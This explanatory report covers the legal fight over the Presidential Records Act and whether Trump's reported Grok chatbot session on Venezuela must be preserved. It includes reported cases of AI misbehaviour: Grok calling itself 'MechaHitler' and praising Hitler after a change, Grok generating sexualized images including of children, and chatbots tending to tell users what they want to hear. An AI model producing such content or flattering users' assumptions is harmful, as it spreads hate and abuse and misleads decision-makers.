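OLC first argues that the ruling should be limited to its facts. The 1974 law covered one President, who had already left office and had an agreement that would have let him destroy evidence, while the 1978 Act covers every President indefinitely. Gaiser also argues that the Court was wrong because it relied on laws about agency records and assumed that executive privilege would protect the President well enough.

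He also points out that Nixon never questioned whether Congress had the power to pass the law, so the Court never ruled on it. Point of Order counts the same fact against OLC, saying "no one had ever made" its claim "before". The question may be technically open, but the Court wrote that Congress "can legitimately act" to replace the old system. The Congressional Research Service reads that as an explicit statement that Congress had the authority, even though the Court did not name the source of that authority.

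The plaintiffs wanted Bates to treat the 1977 ruling as controlling. He declined because the Act was written for future Presidents, not in response to a threat from a particular one. He used the ruling as a guide and weighed the Act himself. That makes his decision more vulnerable on appeal than if the Supreme Court had already decided the question, but less dependent on the special facts of Watergate.

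Fonzone gives the precedent more weight and finds OLC's reasons for discarding it thin. OLC claims that the Supreme Court has since adopted a more thoughtful approach, citing *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), a case about suing federal officials for damages. OLC's argument therefore rests mostly on *Mazars*, which did not involve a preservation law.

OLC's position also contradicts its own earlier view. In 1978 one of its senior lawyers, Lawrence Hammond, told Congress that making a President's official papers public property was "not subject to serious challenge". In a footnote, Gaiser calls this an observation made in passing that "has not withstood the test of time". By Fonzone's count, OLC has issued at least three formal opinions on the Act since 2004 and did not question whether it was constitutional in any of them.

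### Candor, staff time and the President's exclusive powers

OLC says that even if Congress has a power that covers presidential papers, the Act interferes too much with the presidency. Advisers may keep unpopular advice to themselves if they expect the public to read it one day. With so many records to review, staff may release something confidential by mistake. The work also takes time they could spend advising the President.

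Bates found these burdens slight. The public must wait years for the records, and a President can claim privilege even after that. The government gave him no evidence of how burdensome compliance is. When he asked its lawyers for a case in which the work of carrying out a valid law had violated the separation of powers, they could not name one. He also thought it telling that the White House was willing to impose similar record-keeping rules on itself.

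OLC has a partial answer about privilege, because claiming it can be politically damaging and a later President may refuse to back a predecessor's claim. Once a former President dies, only the incumbent can claim privilege. Bates replies that a court can always review a claim, but that doesn't help if nobody is willing to make one. Still, OLC cites no adviser who held back advice because of the Act.

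The argument about candor applies only to the prompts in a chatbot exchange. A President might phrase a question more carefully if he expected historians to read it, but archiving the log would not make Grok's answer less frank.

The Maduro question concerns a President's deliberations about seizing a foreign leader, an area where OLC claims the most protection from Congress. OLC says that Congress can't inquire into decisions that the Constitution leaves to the President alone, and it counts diplomacy and national defense among them. It concedes in a footnote that these subjects often border on matters where Congress may legislate.

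But OLC's rule is about what Congress may find out, and the Act keeps the log in the executive branch. Trump could also preserve his chats, as Raskin and Garcia ask, without showing them to Congress. Their request for a briefing is more open to OLC's objection.

### Whether part of the Act could survive

OLC says the entire Act is invalid. Courts usually strike down only the invalid part of a law if the rest can operate without it, but Gaiser argues that the Act lacks any valid legislative purpose and that this basic defect affects all of it. He writes that a few provisions might be harmless alone, but that Congress would not have wanted them without the rest.

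The Congressional Research Service points to a clause in which Congress said the opposite, that if a court holds any provision invalid, the others remain in force. OLC's discussion of the issue doesn't mention the clause. A court that objected only to congressional access could therefore strike down that provision and leave in place the rules on ownership and preservation, which are the ones that matter for the Grok log. The clause would make no difference if a court accepted OLC's main argument that Congress had no power to regulate presidential records at all.

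### Whom the injunction binds

Bates issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that governs the defendants' conduct until the lawsuit ends. The order requires them to comply with the Act and bars them from relying on OLC's opinion or Warrington's memo. Bates delayed the order by six days, so it took effect on 26 May. He refused to suspend it during the appeal.

Two sets of plaintiffs had sued: the American Historical Association with the watchdog group American Oversight, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation with Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. The first pair named individual offices and officials as defendants, including the National Security Council, the Council of Economic Advisers, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Homeland Security Advisor Stephen Miller. The second pair named the Executive Office of the President (EOP), so the order covers the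 entire EOP. An injunction against an office generally also binds employees who know about the injunction.

The injunction does not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance. Courts generally may not order a President to perform his official duties in a particular way, and Bates followed that rule. He did not decide whether a court can give such orders to a Vice President, since he could order Vance's staff to comply instead. He also excluded the National Archives and the Justice Department, because the plaintiffs had not shown that either was harming them.

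The American Historical Association and American Oversight also wanted officials to tell the court whenever they knew that Trump had destroyed or failed to keep a presidential record. Bates refused, calling this unworkable and too intrusive. The injunction therefore doesn't require an aide who sees Trump delete a Grok conversation to report it. Bates also thought it was too early to issue an order about what Trump might do with records after he leaves office.

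Neither Musk nor xAI is a defendant. The injunction covers the U.S. DOGE Service, the cost-cutting operation associated with Musk, but he was no longer an adviser by the time of the Grok session.

### Trump's chats and his aides' chats

The table assumes that the Act is valid and that the chat is a presidential record.

| Who used the chatbot, and when | Duty under the Act | Effect of the injunction |
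|---|---|---|
| Trump, before 26 May 2026 | Trump must preserve the chat | None on Trump, but staff must keep any copy they still hold |
| Trump, since 26 May | Trump must preserve the chat | None on Trump, but staff must keep any copy they receive |
| An aide, before 26 May | The White House must preserve the chat | None at the time, but staff must now keep the chat if it survives |
| An aide, since 26 May | The White House must preserve the chat | Staff must keep the chat from the start |

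The reported Grok session belongs in the first row. Trump's duty to preserve it comes only from the Act, not from a court order. But if an aide typed the questions or received the answer from Trump, a court order now requires that aide to keep any surviving copy, even though the session took place five months before the order.

An aide who deleted an official chat in April could not have violated an injunction that Bates had not yet issued, but may still have breached the Act. OLC's opinion would help the aide explain a deletion in April, but not one in December 2025.

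Since May, a federal court has required White House staff to do what Raskin and Garcia's letter says they must. No such order covers Trump, and his own lawyers call the statute behind the letter void. Bates's reasoning still supports the letter in Trump's case. Bates writes that a President "is not free to disregard valid laws", which applies to a President's own prompts as much as to an aide's.

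His ruling is also provisional. The plaintiffs had to show only that they were likely to win at this stage, so Bates has not finally decided whether the Act is constitutional. But the letter has good reason to treat the Act as law for now, because Congress hasn't repealed it, no court has struck it down, and the only court known to have ruled on OLC's argument rejected it.

### The appeal

The plaintiffs responded to the government's appeal on 19 August, according to American Oversight's *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026). American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) reports that a week later three groups outside the case, made up of lawmakers, national security veterans and former U.S. archivists, each filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs and rejecting the claim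 that the Act is unconstitutional.

On the morning of the argument, NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) summarized the administration's claim that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, not the American people. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer, told NPR that the case was one of many attempts to pare back Watergate-era laws.

The judges appear to have been skeptical. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) reports that they pressed the government hard on private ownership. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that they kept looking for a limit on the President's authority over his work documents. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), relaying a New York Times account, describes the panel as "deeply doubtful" and says one judge called the government's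 position "sad".

The question about limits is difficult for the government because, under the practice OLC wants to restore, a President could give away his official papers, sell them or leave them to his heirs. Trump could then erase a chatbot conversation about a military operation as soon as he had read the answer, or sell the log after leaving office. OLC's main safeguard is that Congress could negotiate for particular documents or subpoena them, which works only if Congress knows they exist.

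The plaintiffs could still lose despite the skeptical questions. The D.C. Circuit could cancel the injunction without deciding whether the Act is valid, for example by holding that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. White House staff would then have no court order to follow, but Raskin and Garcia could still argue that the Act covers chatbots. If the court instead accepted OLC's view, their claim under the Act would fail for both Trump's chats and his aides', unless the Supreme Court reversed.

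## Finding out who can enforce preservation and who can see the records

Even if the D.C. Circuit upholds the Act, few people will be able to make Trump comply with it. Requiring the White House to keep a chatbot log, obtaining a copy while Trump is President, and reading it after he leaves are three separate powers. A judge can order staff to keep a log, though the plaintiffs can't see it for years. A House committee can demand a copy from the company that runs the chatbot, but it can't manage the White House's own records. Historians have to wait until 2034 to read the log.

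Trump has most of the control until January 2029. Section 2203(f), in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, lets the Archivist store a sitting President's records but forbids the Archivist to disclose them unless the President directs it. The Archivist also can't compel the President to keep records. When someone unlawfully removes an agency's records, the Federal Records Act lets the Archivist notify Congress or ask the Attorney General to act. The Presidential Records Act has no equivalent provision, as Judge Bates pointed out in *American Historical Association et al. v. Donald Trump et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

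### What two ranking members can do

Raskin and Garcia can ask questions, publicize them and put people on notice, but they can't compel anyone to answer because ranking members don't control their committees.

Garcia had demanded that agencies preserve their records before the October letter made the same demand of the White House. On 27 August 2026 he wrote to 40 agencies and the National Archives about their duty to preserve records, including Signal messages, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Agencies Not Destroy Records* (2026). Those letters relied on the Federal Records Act, which doesn't apply to Trump's own records. Also on 27 August, he, Raskin and two other senior Democrats led the brief by members of Congress defending the Presidential Records Act on appeal.

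Members of the minority can also write to companies. On 29 October 2025 Garcia and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sent retention requests to the chief executives of X and Truth Social, Trump's own social network, after reporters found that Trump had meant a Truth Social post to Attorney General Pam Bondi to be a private message. According to the Office of Congressman Suhas Subramanyam's *Congressman Suhas Subramanyam and Ranking Member Robert Garcia Investigate Trump Administration's Truth* (2025), the two companies were to keep, from 20 January 2025 onward, relevant messages and other content "belonging to or including" anyone in the administration.

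The request to X may matter for the Grok session, although it was sent weeks earlier and doesn't appear to have been written with chatbots in mind. If Trump questioned Grok through his own X account, the conversation was arguably "content" belonging to a member of the administration, and X had notice before the session began. The request less clearly covers a session on Musk's account, because he had left the government, though the word "including" might cover one in which Trump took part. It is even less clear that it covers a session in the standalone Grok app, because the request went to X.

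No law enforces a retention request itself, but a company that receives one and then deletes the material can't claim that nobody asked for it to be kept. Raskin and Garcia addressed the Grok letter only to Trump, though they could have sent Grok's operator a copy without a majority. This is a weakness because a consumer Grok chat can disappear from the company's systems within 30 days of being deleted.

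### The briefing and the new House majority

In their letter, Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November, which was Veterans Day, a federal holiday. By early December there was no public report that the White House had given or refused it. Because they asked for a private session, it may have happened without being reported. The only White House reply in the coverage came before the deadline, when an official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". Kimmins quotes the statement, which doesn't mention a briefing.

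Relations between Garcia and the White House were poor that week. On 9 November Will Scharf, by then White House Counsel, sent Garcia a letter warning him about the investigations Democrats were planning. *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump* (Skinner, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that the administration "will not be cowed by unlawful process". On the day of the briefing deadline, Garcia answered that Congress's authority doesn't depend on the White House's permission. As Skinner reports them, neither statement was about chatbots, but the White House had little reason to volunteer a briefing while it was warning Garcia against his subpoenas.

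The Republican majority controls House subpoenas until the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over. Democrats won the House on 3 November and, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026), the Senate too. By 22 November they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Garcia is expected to chair the Oversight Committee, and Raskin is in line to chair Judiciary. The new House will first have to adopt its rules and fill its committees, which usually takes some weeks.

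House rules let a committee issue subpoenas by majority vote or authorize its chair to issue them alone. Contempt takes longer because the committee can only recommend it, and the full House must vote. With 258 seats, Democrats could lose 40 of their own members on that vote and still have 218, a majority of the whole House.

It is unclear whether they will use this power on Grok. Skinner lists the priorities Garcia announced on election day as the Trump family, corporate corruption, immigration enforcement and the Jeffrey Epstein files. Later in November, Garcia wrote to a dozen people close to Trump ahead of investigations into the administration and the family's business dealings, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump*.

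### What a subpoena to a chatbot company would meet

A subpoena to Grok's operator would be most useful for preserving the log. From the day the subpoena arrived, the company could no longer safely delete the log, because destroying material to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime. This would be true even if lawyers then argued for years about whether the committee could read the log.

The first obstacle to seeing the records is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing the contents. Its exceptions don't name Congress. It is unsettled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under the law, but a company that wanted to resist disclosure would certainly cite it. The law lets a company disclose contents with the user's consent, so if the account was Musk's, he could probably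 remove this obstacle by consenting.

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) is the larger obstacle, and its facts are similar. In 2019 House committees subpoenaed Trump's accounting firm and two banks for his financial records, and Trump sued to stop the companies from complying. The Supreme Court held that a subpoena for a President's information raises separation-of-powers problems even when it goes to a third party. It left the lower courts to apply the test that OLC now uses against the Act, without saying what result the test should produce.

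A committee investigating Grok could say it was considering a bill to extend the 20-day forwarding rule to chatbots. That is a proper purpose, but Congress could write the bill without knowing what Trump asked. To show why the law needs changing, the committee would need to know whether a log exists, whose account holds it, and whether anyone deleted it. A subpoena limited to those facts would have a good chance of being upheld under *Mazars*.

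A demand for the text of the conversations would need a different justification, such as a bill on war powers. Raskin and Garcia already have part of that justification, because their letter complains that Trump "consulted Grok—but not Congress" before the Venezuelan operation. But a President's objection grows stronger the closer the committee gets to asking why he used force. A demand for one day's conversations would also be more likely to succeed than one for every question he has ever asked a chatbot.

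If the Act is valid, Trump would give something up whether he called the session official or personal. He could claim executive privilege if he called it official, but he would concede that the log belongs to the United States. Because executive privilege protects the work of the office, calling the session personal would leave him with the protections of *Mazars*, which concerned personal papers. Under the OLC opinion's theory, he could claim the privilege without conceding ownership, because even his official papers are his own.

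Delay favors Trump. The House Oversight Committee subpoenaed Trump's accounting firm in April 2019 and reached a settlement for the records in September 2022, 41 months later. If a subpoena issued in February 2027 took as long to resolve, the dispute would end in July 2030, eighteen months after Trump's term. Voters could also have returned the House to the Republicans by then.

Contempt might not be faster. The House can refer a contempt case to the Justice Department, and a conviction carries between one month and a year in jail. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former Trump advisers who defied subpoenas about the January 6 attack on the Capitol, each served four months after President Biden's Justice Department prosecuted them. Trump's Justice Department could decline to prosecute Musk or a company executive, and the House would have to bring a civil suit or wait. Prosecutors generally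 have five years to bring a federal charge, so someone who defied a subpoena in 2027 could still be charged under the next President.

### What courts will review

Outsiders who sue over presidential records have usually lost. Researchers lost on this issue in *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the first of several D.C. Circuit rulings in the suit over the Reagan White House's email. The judges held that the Act implicitly bars courts from reviewing how a President manages material that everyone agrees is a presidential record. Congress had given him "virtually complete control" of it during his term, and had protected itself through the disposal procedure.

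Suppose the White House accepted that the Grok log was a presidential record, obtained the Archivist's views and then deleted it because it judged the log to have no value. A historian who thought the log valuable could not ask a judge to overrule that judgment.

The second ruling, *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), gave courts a limited power to review White House guidelines "outlining what is, and what is not" a presidential record, so that a President can't shield agency files from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act by calling them presidential records. A written rule that no chatbot exchange is ever a presidential record might therefore be open to challenge, but a failure to save one chat would not be. Courts might not allow even the challenge to the rule, because the 1993 judges were worried about Presidents classifying too many records as presidential,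 and under this rule the White House would classify too few.

*Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Trump* (2019) is the closest precedent to a Grok session in Private Chat. Early in Trump's first term, reporters found that White House staff were using apps that erase messages after someone reads them. Two watchdog groups sought mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a clear and specific legal duty, but lost in the D.C. Circuit. The Act requires a President to take the steps "necessary" to preserve records but lets him choose them, and the White House's February 2017 memo already instructed staff to save such messages. The remaining question was whether staff obeyed the memo, and the judges refused to get involved in "micromanaging" the President's daily operations.

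A lower court reached a similar result in 2020, when Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed a suit over Trump's alleged failure to keep records of his meetings with foreign leaders. The suit failed partly because of the rule that later led Bates to exclude Trump from his injunction.

The government relied on these precedents in 2026, but Bates concluded from the government's own position that they did not bar the suit. The first *Armstrong* ruling protects decisions that a President makes under the Act from court review. Warrington's memo was not such a decision, because the White House had declared the Act void and its lawyers twice confirmed in court that the memo was issued under the President's inherent powers. The plaintiffs could therefore claim that the President was violating the Constitution by overriding a law Congress had passed. Bates also treated the new policy as reclassifying every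 presidential record as the President's own property, which courts may review under the 1993 ruling.

Bates also had to find that the plaintiffs were suffering an injury. The government objected that nobody could request today's records for at least eight years. Bates answered that the harm happens when somebody fails to save a record, since winning the case later won't bring it back. He found a risk to records on personal devices, records the President or Vice President creates, and records the President discards. The Grok session could belong to any of these categories.

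Under his reasoning, a White House that rejects the Act outright is easier to sue than one that accepts it and keeps poor records. If the administration permanently dropped OLC's theory and returned to the 2017 memo, a suit over missing chatbot logs would look much more like the one that failed in 2019. The injunction binds staff for now, but it does not cover Trump or give the plaintiffs a right to inspect logs.

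The Justice Department has a stronger tool, because it can sue to recover government property. In 2022 it sued Navarro for official emails from his time in Trump's first White House, which he had kept in a private ProtonMail account. A judge ordered him to return them in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order the next year. The case is good evidence that keeping an official record in a private account doesn't make it private property. But the power to sue is little help to Raskin and Garcia now, because the lawyers who would have to file the suit work for Trump.

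### When anyone else can read the log

The dates below assume that Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029 and that the National Archives receives the log.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2029 | The Archivist takes custody, and Congress can use a special access route |
| 20 January 2034 | The public can make requests under the Freedom of Information Act |
| 20 January 2041 | The longest restrictions that Trump can impose run out |

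The restrictions apply only if Trump specifies, before he leaves office, which records contain material in the categories the Act lists, such as defense and foreign policy secrets, trade secrets, appointments to office and confidential communications that request or submit advice. All other records open to requests after five years at the latest.

The category for advice covers communications between the President and his advisers, or among the advisers. Congress had no reason in 1978 to consider whether software could be an adviser. If Grok counts as one, Trump could close its answer about Maduro until 2041. Otherwise, the answer opens in 2034 unless another restriction applies. Raskin and Garcia describe the exchange as "advice", which helps their argument that it was official but would also help Trump keep it closed for longer.

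A request in January 2034 would not produce the log that month. Before releasing anything, the Archivist must notify both Trump and the incumbent president, who have 60 days to object, and either can extend that period by up to 30 days. If Trump claims privilege and the incumbent supports him, the log stays closed. If the incumbent doesn't, the Archivist must release it 90 days after receiving the claim, unless Trump persuades a court to block the release. With all these delays, a request made on 20 January 2034 could take until 19 July, not counting time for searching and review.

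The actual wait will probably be longer. Records from Trump's first term opened to requests in January 2026, and by spring the Freedom of the Press Foundation alone had 15 requests pending, it told Bates's court.

Classified material can stay closed after 2041, because the end of Trump's restrictions doesn't declassify anything. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified records automatically declassifies most of them at the end of the year they turn 25. If that rule still applies, a classified exchange from December 2025 would open at the end of 2050, though the order lets agencies keep some records classified longer. A question about how Venezuelans would feel probably wouldn't be classified, but a prompt that described the plan for the raid could be, even though a private company's servers had already stored it.

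Once Trump leaves office, a House or Senate committee can ask the Archivist for restricted records without waiting until 2034, if it needs them for business within its jurisdiction and can't get them elsewhere. House Oversight Democrats say the Oversight Committee has primary jurisdiction over the Act, which would help it justify a request. A court can also order access through a subpoena, and the next President can consult the records for current business.

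The route has worked against Trump before. In August 2021 the House committee investigating the January 6 attack asked the National Archives for records from his first White House. Trump claimed privilege, and President Biden refused to support most of his claims. In January 2022, a year after Trump left office, the Supreme Court declined to block the release. But the National Archives already held those records. If the Grok log is still in Musk's account in January 2029, the Archivist won't have it to hand over, and the first step will be a suit like the one against Navarro.

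### Penalties for destroying a record

The Presidential Records Act has no criminal penalties and provides only for workplace discipline of employees who break its messaging rule, so prosecutors would have to use general criminal laws in title 18 of the U.S. Code.

| Section | What the prosecutor must show | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 2071 | Willful and unlawful destruction of a record filed in a public office or with a public officer | 3 years |
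| 641 | Theft or knowing conversion of government property, including records | 10 years, or 1 if it is worth $1,000 or less |
| 1505 | Corrupt obstruction of a congressional inquiry | 5 years |
| 1519 | Destruction of a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation | 20 years |

Section 2071 also bars a records custodian convicted under it from holding federal office, though lawyers doubt that a statute can add to the Constitution's qualifications for President.

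These laws are hard to apply to a lost chat. A conversation that existed only in a consumer app may never have been "filed", and if the app erased it on schedule, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone acted willfully. Someone who opened the account in October 2026, after TIME's report, and deleted that one conversation would face much greater legal risk. An aide who deleted an official chat in April 2026 would have a nearly complete defense in the OLC opinion.

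Past cases suggest that prosecutors seldom act unless secrets or obstruction are involved. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's former national security adviser, took classified documents from the National Archives and cut some of them up. He pleaded guilty in 2005 to a misdemeanor involving classified material and paid a $50,000 fine. The National Archives confirmed in 2022 that Trump had torn up papers during his first term, some of which staff had taped back together, but nobody was charged for tearing them up. Federal prosecutors did charge Trump with keeping defense secrets at Mar-a-Lago and obstructing the government's efforts to recover them, but their case did not rest on the Act. A judge dismissed it in 2024, ruling that the special prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, and the government dropped its appeal against Trump after he won the election.

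A President has further protection from prosecution. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute a sitting President, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former Presidents at least presumptive immunity for official acts. Courts have not yet decided whether deleting a chatbot log is an official act. Aides and Musk have no such immunity, but Trump can pardon them before he leaves office. Without a pardon, the usual five-year limit for prosecuting a deletion in December 2025 would expire in December 2030, giving the next administration less than two years to find out what happened and bring a case.

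## Weighing the letter's reasons and the reactions to it

Raskin and Garcia argue that the White House's chatbot records matter because chatbots make mistakes that can affect decisions about war, using them can expose secrets, and their designers can slant the answers. The legal duty to preserve records doesn't depend on these reasons, but they help in judging how much the country would lose if the Grok log disappeared.

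### Errors in decisions about war

In the letter posted by House Judiciary Democrats, Raskin and Garcia object that Trump consulted Grok instead of Congress before sending forces to Venezuela. They would have the same complaint if he had consulted a general or nobody. They also object to Grok itself, calling the technology "demonstrably error-prone" and citing two episodes from the war with Iran.

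CNN reported one of them on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the military that spring and alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and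 stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. In one source's judgment, the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The ship episode is the letter's best evidence for keeping prompts. By the time the chatbot's error reached commanders, it looked like ordinary intelligence, and officials found the error only by checking the material behind the report. A chatbot's error could go unnoticed in a White House memo in the same way, and the saved exchange might be the only way to trace it.

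The evidence from the school strike is more mixed. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Raskin and Garcia write that the strike killed at least 123 children and was due in part to the military's "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology", quoting a Bloomberg investigation that also appeared on 18 September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of that investigation, says Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials also blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. The letter mentions only AI, though the words "in part" leave room for the other causes.

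Six months earlier, Albergotti (2026) had reported nearly the opposite in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told him that human analysts were at fault. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have revealed the school, but the analysts missed these signs or never updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* likewise reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

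These accounts can be partly reconciled, since analysts may have left bad information in the database and other people may then have trusted software that used it. Bloomberg's investigation is later and draws on people involved in the official review, so it probably deserves more weight, but the Pentagon hasn't published that review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that a system called Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human made the final decision, which could be true even if Maven recommended the site.

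The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven as a Palantir platform that combines radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target, and suggests how. Albergotti adds that language models such as Claude supply it with summaries of documents. Maven is therefore not a chatbot of the kind Trump reportedly used, and Raskin and Garcia go beyond the reporting when they raise the possibility, even conditionally, that the military killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot".

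O'Connor (2026) describes a different danger in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Former officials said the military's AI systems largely worked as intended, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Saved prompts might help investigators reconstruct a hurried decision, but they would not give anyone more time to check a target.

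The Korea Times notes that neither episode establishes a role for Grok. The letter also doesn't show that Grok gave Trump bad advice about Venezuela. Grok reportedly predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's fall, and celebrations did follow. Albergotti mentions reports that Claude was used in capturing Maduro, which would be a more direct military use of AI.

A correct forecast can still be a poor basis for a decision. *Democrats Trying to Get Hold of Trump's Grok Conversations* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the attack killed 100 people, and a prediction about celebrations doesn't cover deaths. The log could show whether Trump also asked about casualties and how he worded the question. The wording matters because chatbots tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. "Would Venezuelans be glad to see him go?" is more likely to get an encouraging answer than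 "What could go wrong if we seized him?"

### What a chatbot company could see

Raskin and Garcia's second reason is that "unsecured use" of chatbots by Trump and his closest advisers creates security risks. They cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who shared information about impending strikes with his wife, brother and personal lawyer over unsecured channels. They also cite a soldier whom the Justice Department charged in April 2026 with using classified information to bet on Maduro's ouster. Both cases support their complaint about carelessness with secrets, but neither leak came through a chatbot. No one has reported that anything leaked from the Grok session.

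The risk is still real, because a chatbot must process the prompt in readable form to answer it, and a consumer chatbot normally runs on computers the company controls. The company can therefore see the question, the answer, any uploaded file, the account and the time, unless it has built a system that prevents this. Signal encrypts messages between users' devices, so its operator can't read them. In that respect, a President who types a secret into a consumer chatbot exposes it to more people than one who sends it over Signal to the right person.

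A company's privacy rules may limit which employees can read a conversation, but only if the company enforces them. A government contract can impose stricter rules, or the government can run a model on its own computers.

Schuler describes a case in which Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to compile information about American naval forces. The company could describe the tracking software the user built, the ship identifiers it collected and the user's research into weaknesses in shipboard communications. If Trump used a consumer account, a provider that looked into his activity could probably reconstruct his interests in similar detail.

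A prompt can be sensitive without containing classified plans. As reported, Trump's question about Venezuelans' reaction included no date or troop numbers. But anyone who read it in December 2025 would have learned, a few weeks before Maduro's capture, that the President was considering it. The charges against the soldier suggest that somebody could make money from such information.

The letter also emphasizes Musk's business interests in China, a country that supported Maduro. A footnote cites a Newsweek article that puts Tesla's Chinese revenue at $4.7 billion between April and June 2026, about 17 percent of the company's total. But Musk was at the meeting, so he could have heard the question whether or not Trump put it to Grok. Asking Grok also exposed the question to any xAI employees who could open the conversation and to anyone who broke into the company's systems.

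Preserving the log could prolong this exposure if the only copy stays with the company. It would be safer to copy the full log to a White House system, confirm that nothing is missing, and then have the company delete its copy. Raskin and Garcia are right that the records would help future administrations understand the security failures, because officials can't assess what a prompt revealed without knowing its contents.

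Other Democrats had raised the security of government data months earlier. In a February 2026 letter, senators asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would maintain privacy after he promised to make "all appropriate data available" for AI (Office of Sen. Ossoff, 2026). They were asking about a system the Pentagon was adopting for official use, whereas the Oval Office session with Grok may have involved a private account.

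### Influence by the people who design Grok

The third reason is that a chatbot's designers can use it to promote their own views. Raskin and Garcia's main example is from July 2025. By their account, Musk had Grok changed so it would stop giving "politically correct" responses, and it then called itself "MechaHitler", praised Adolf Hitler and advocated a second Holocaust. xAI apologized that month and blamed a code update that made the bot prone to echoing extremist posts on X.

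Whether the cause was Musk's instructions, a faulty update or both, the episode shows that the company can abruptly change Grok's political answers. Raskin and Garcia weaken the point by quoting Grok's own explanation, which blamed "Elon's recent tweaks". A chatbot can't reliably explain why its behavior changed, and Raskin and Garcia themselves call the technology error-prone.

The letter's other example is sexualized images. Raskin and Garcia write that Musk reportedly directed engineers to embrace making sexualized material, and that Grok generated millions of sexualized images over 11 days, including an estimated 23,000 depicting children. The images are evidence of grave harm and of what the company's safeguards allowed. They are weaker evidence of political influence, because users requested them and nobody was trying to steer government policy with them.

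These concerns also predate the letter. *Musk Queried by Democrats Over Grok's Role in Explicit Content* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded answers from Musk in February. That month, the senators who wrote to Hegseth asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's antisemitic and sexual content before adopting the chatbot, and whether it had compared Grok with other systems.

No public evidence shows that anyone adjusted Grok's answers about Venezuela. If Musk's Chinese interests had shaped the reported answer, one would expect it to warn against removing Maduro, but it described him as deeply unpopular. Musk could also have told Trump his opinion directly. Hidden influence is a greater worry when an aide uses a chatbot every day without its owner present, because a slight slant could affect hundreds of memos without anyone noticing.

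Investigators would need more than the conversation to detect such a slant. Chatbot companies usually give their chatbots instructions that users don't see, and these can affect the answers. Trump neither wrote nor received those instructions, so the Act probably doesn't cover them, and investigators would have to get them from the company. Even without them, investigators who had the prompt, the date and the model version could put the same question to other chatbots and compare the answers, or test the same version repeatedly if it was still available.

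### The White House's reply

The White House's known response came from an unnamed official, who told Politico that it preserves "all required records", a statement Kimmins reproduces. The statement could be true even if the White House had kept no chatbot exchanges, because it depends on which records the administration thinks the law requires it to keep.

The injunction binds staff but not Trump, so the official's assurance means more for an aide's ChatGPT account than for questions Trump asked Grok himself. The official did not tell Politico whether chatbot exchanges count as required records, whether a log of the Grok session exists, or whether Trump considers himself bound by the Act.

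In an April letter, Schiff (2026) and other senators had already told the White House Counsel they feared that Trump and his staff would unlawfully destroy records. They asked the Counsel to confirm by 8 May that the White House would continue to obey the Act regardless of OLC's opinion. The statement to Politico does not include that assurance.

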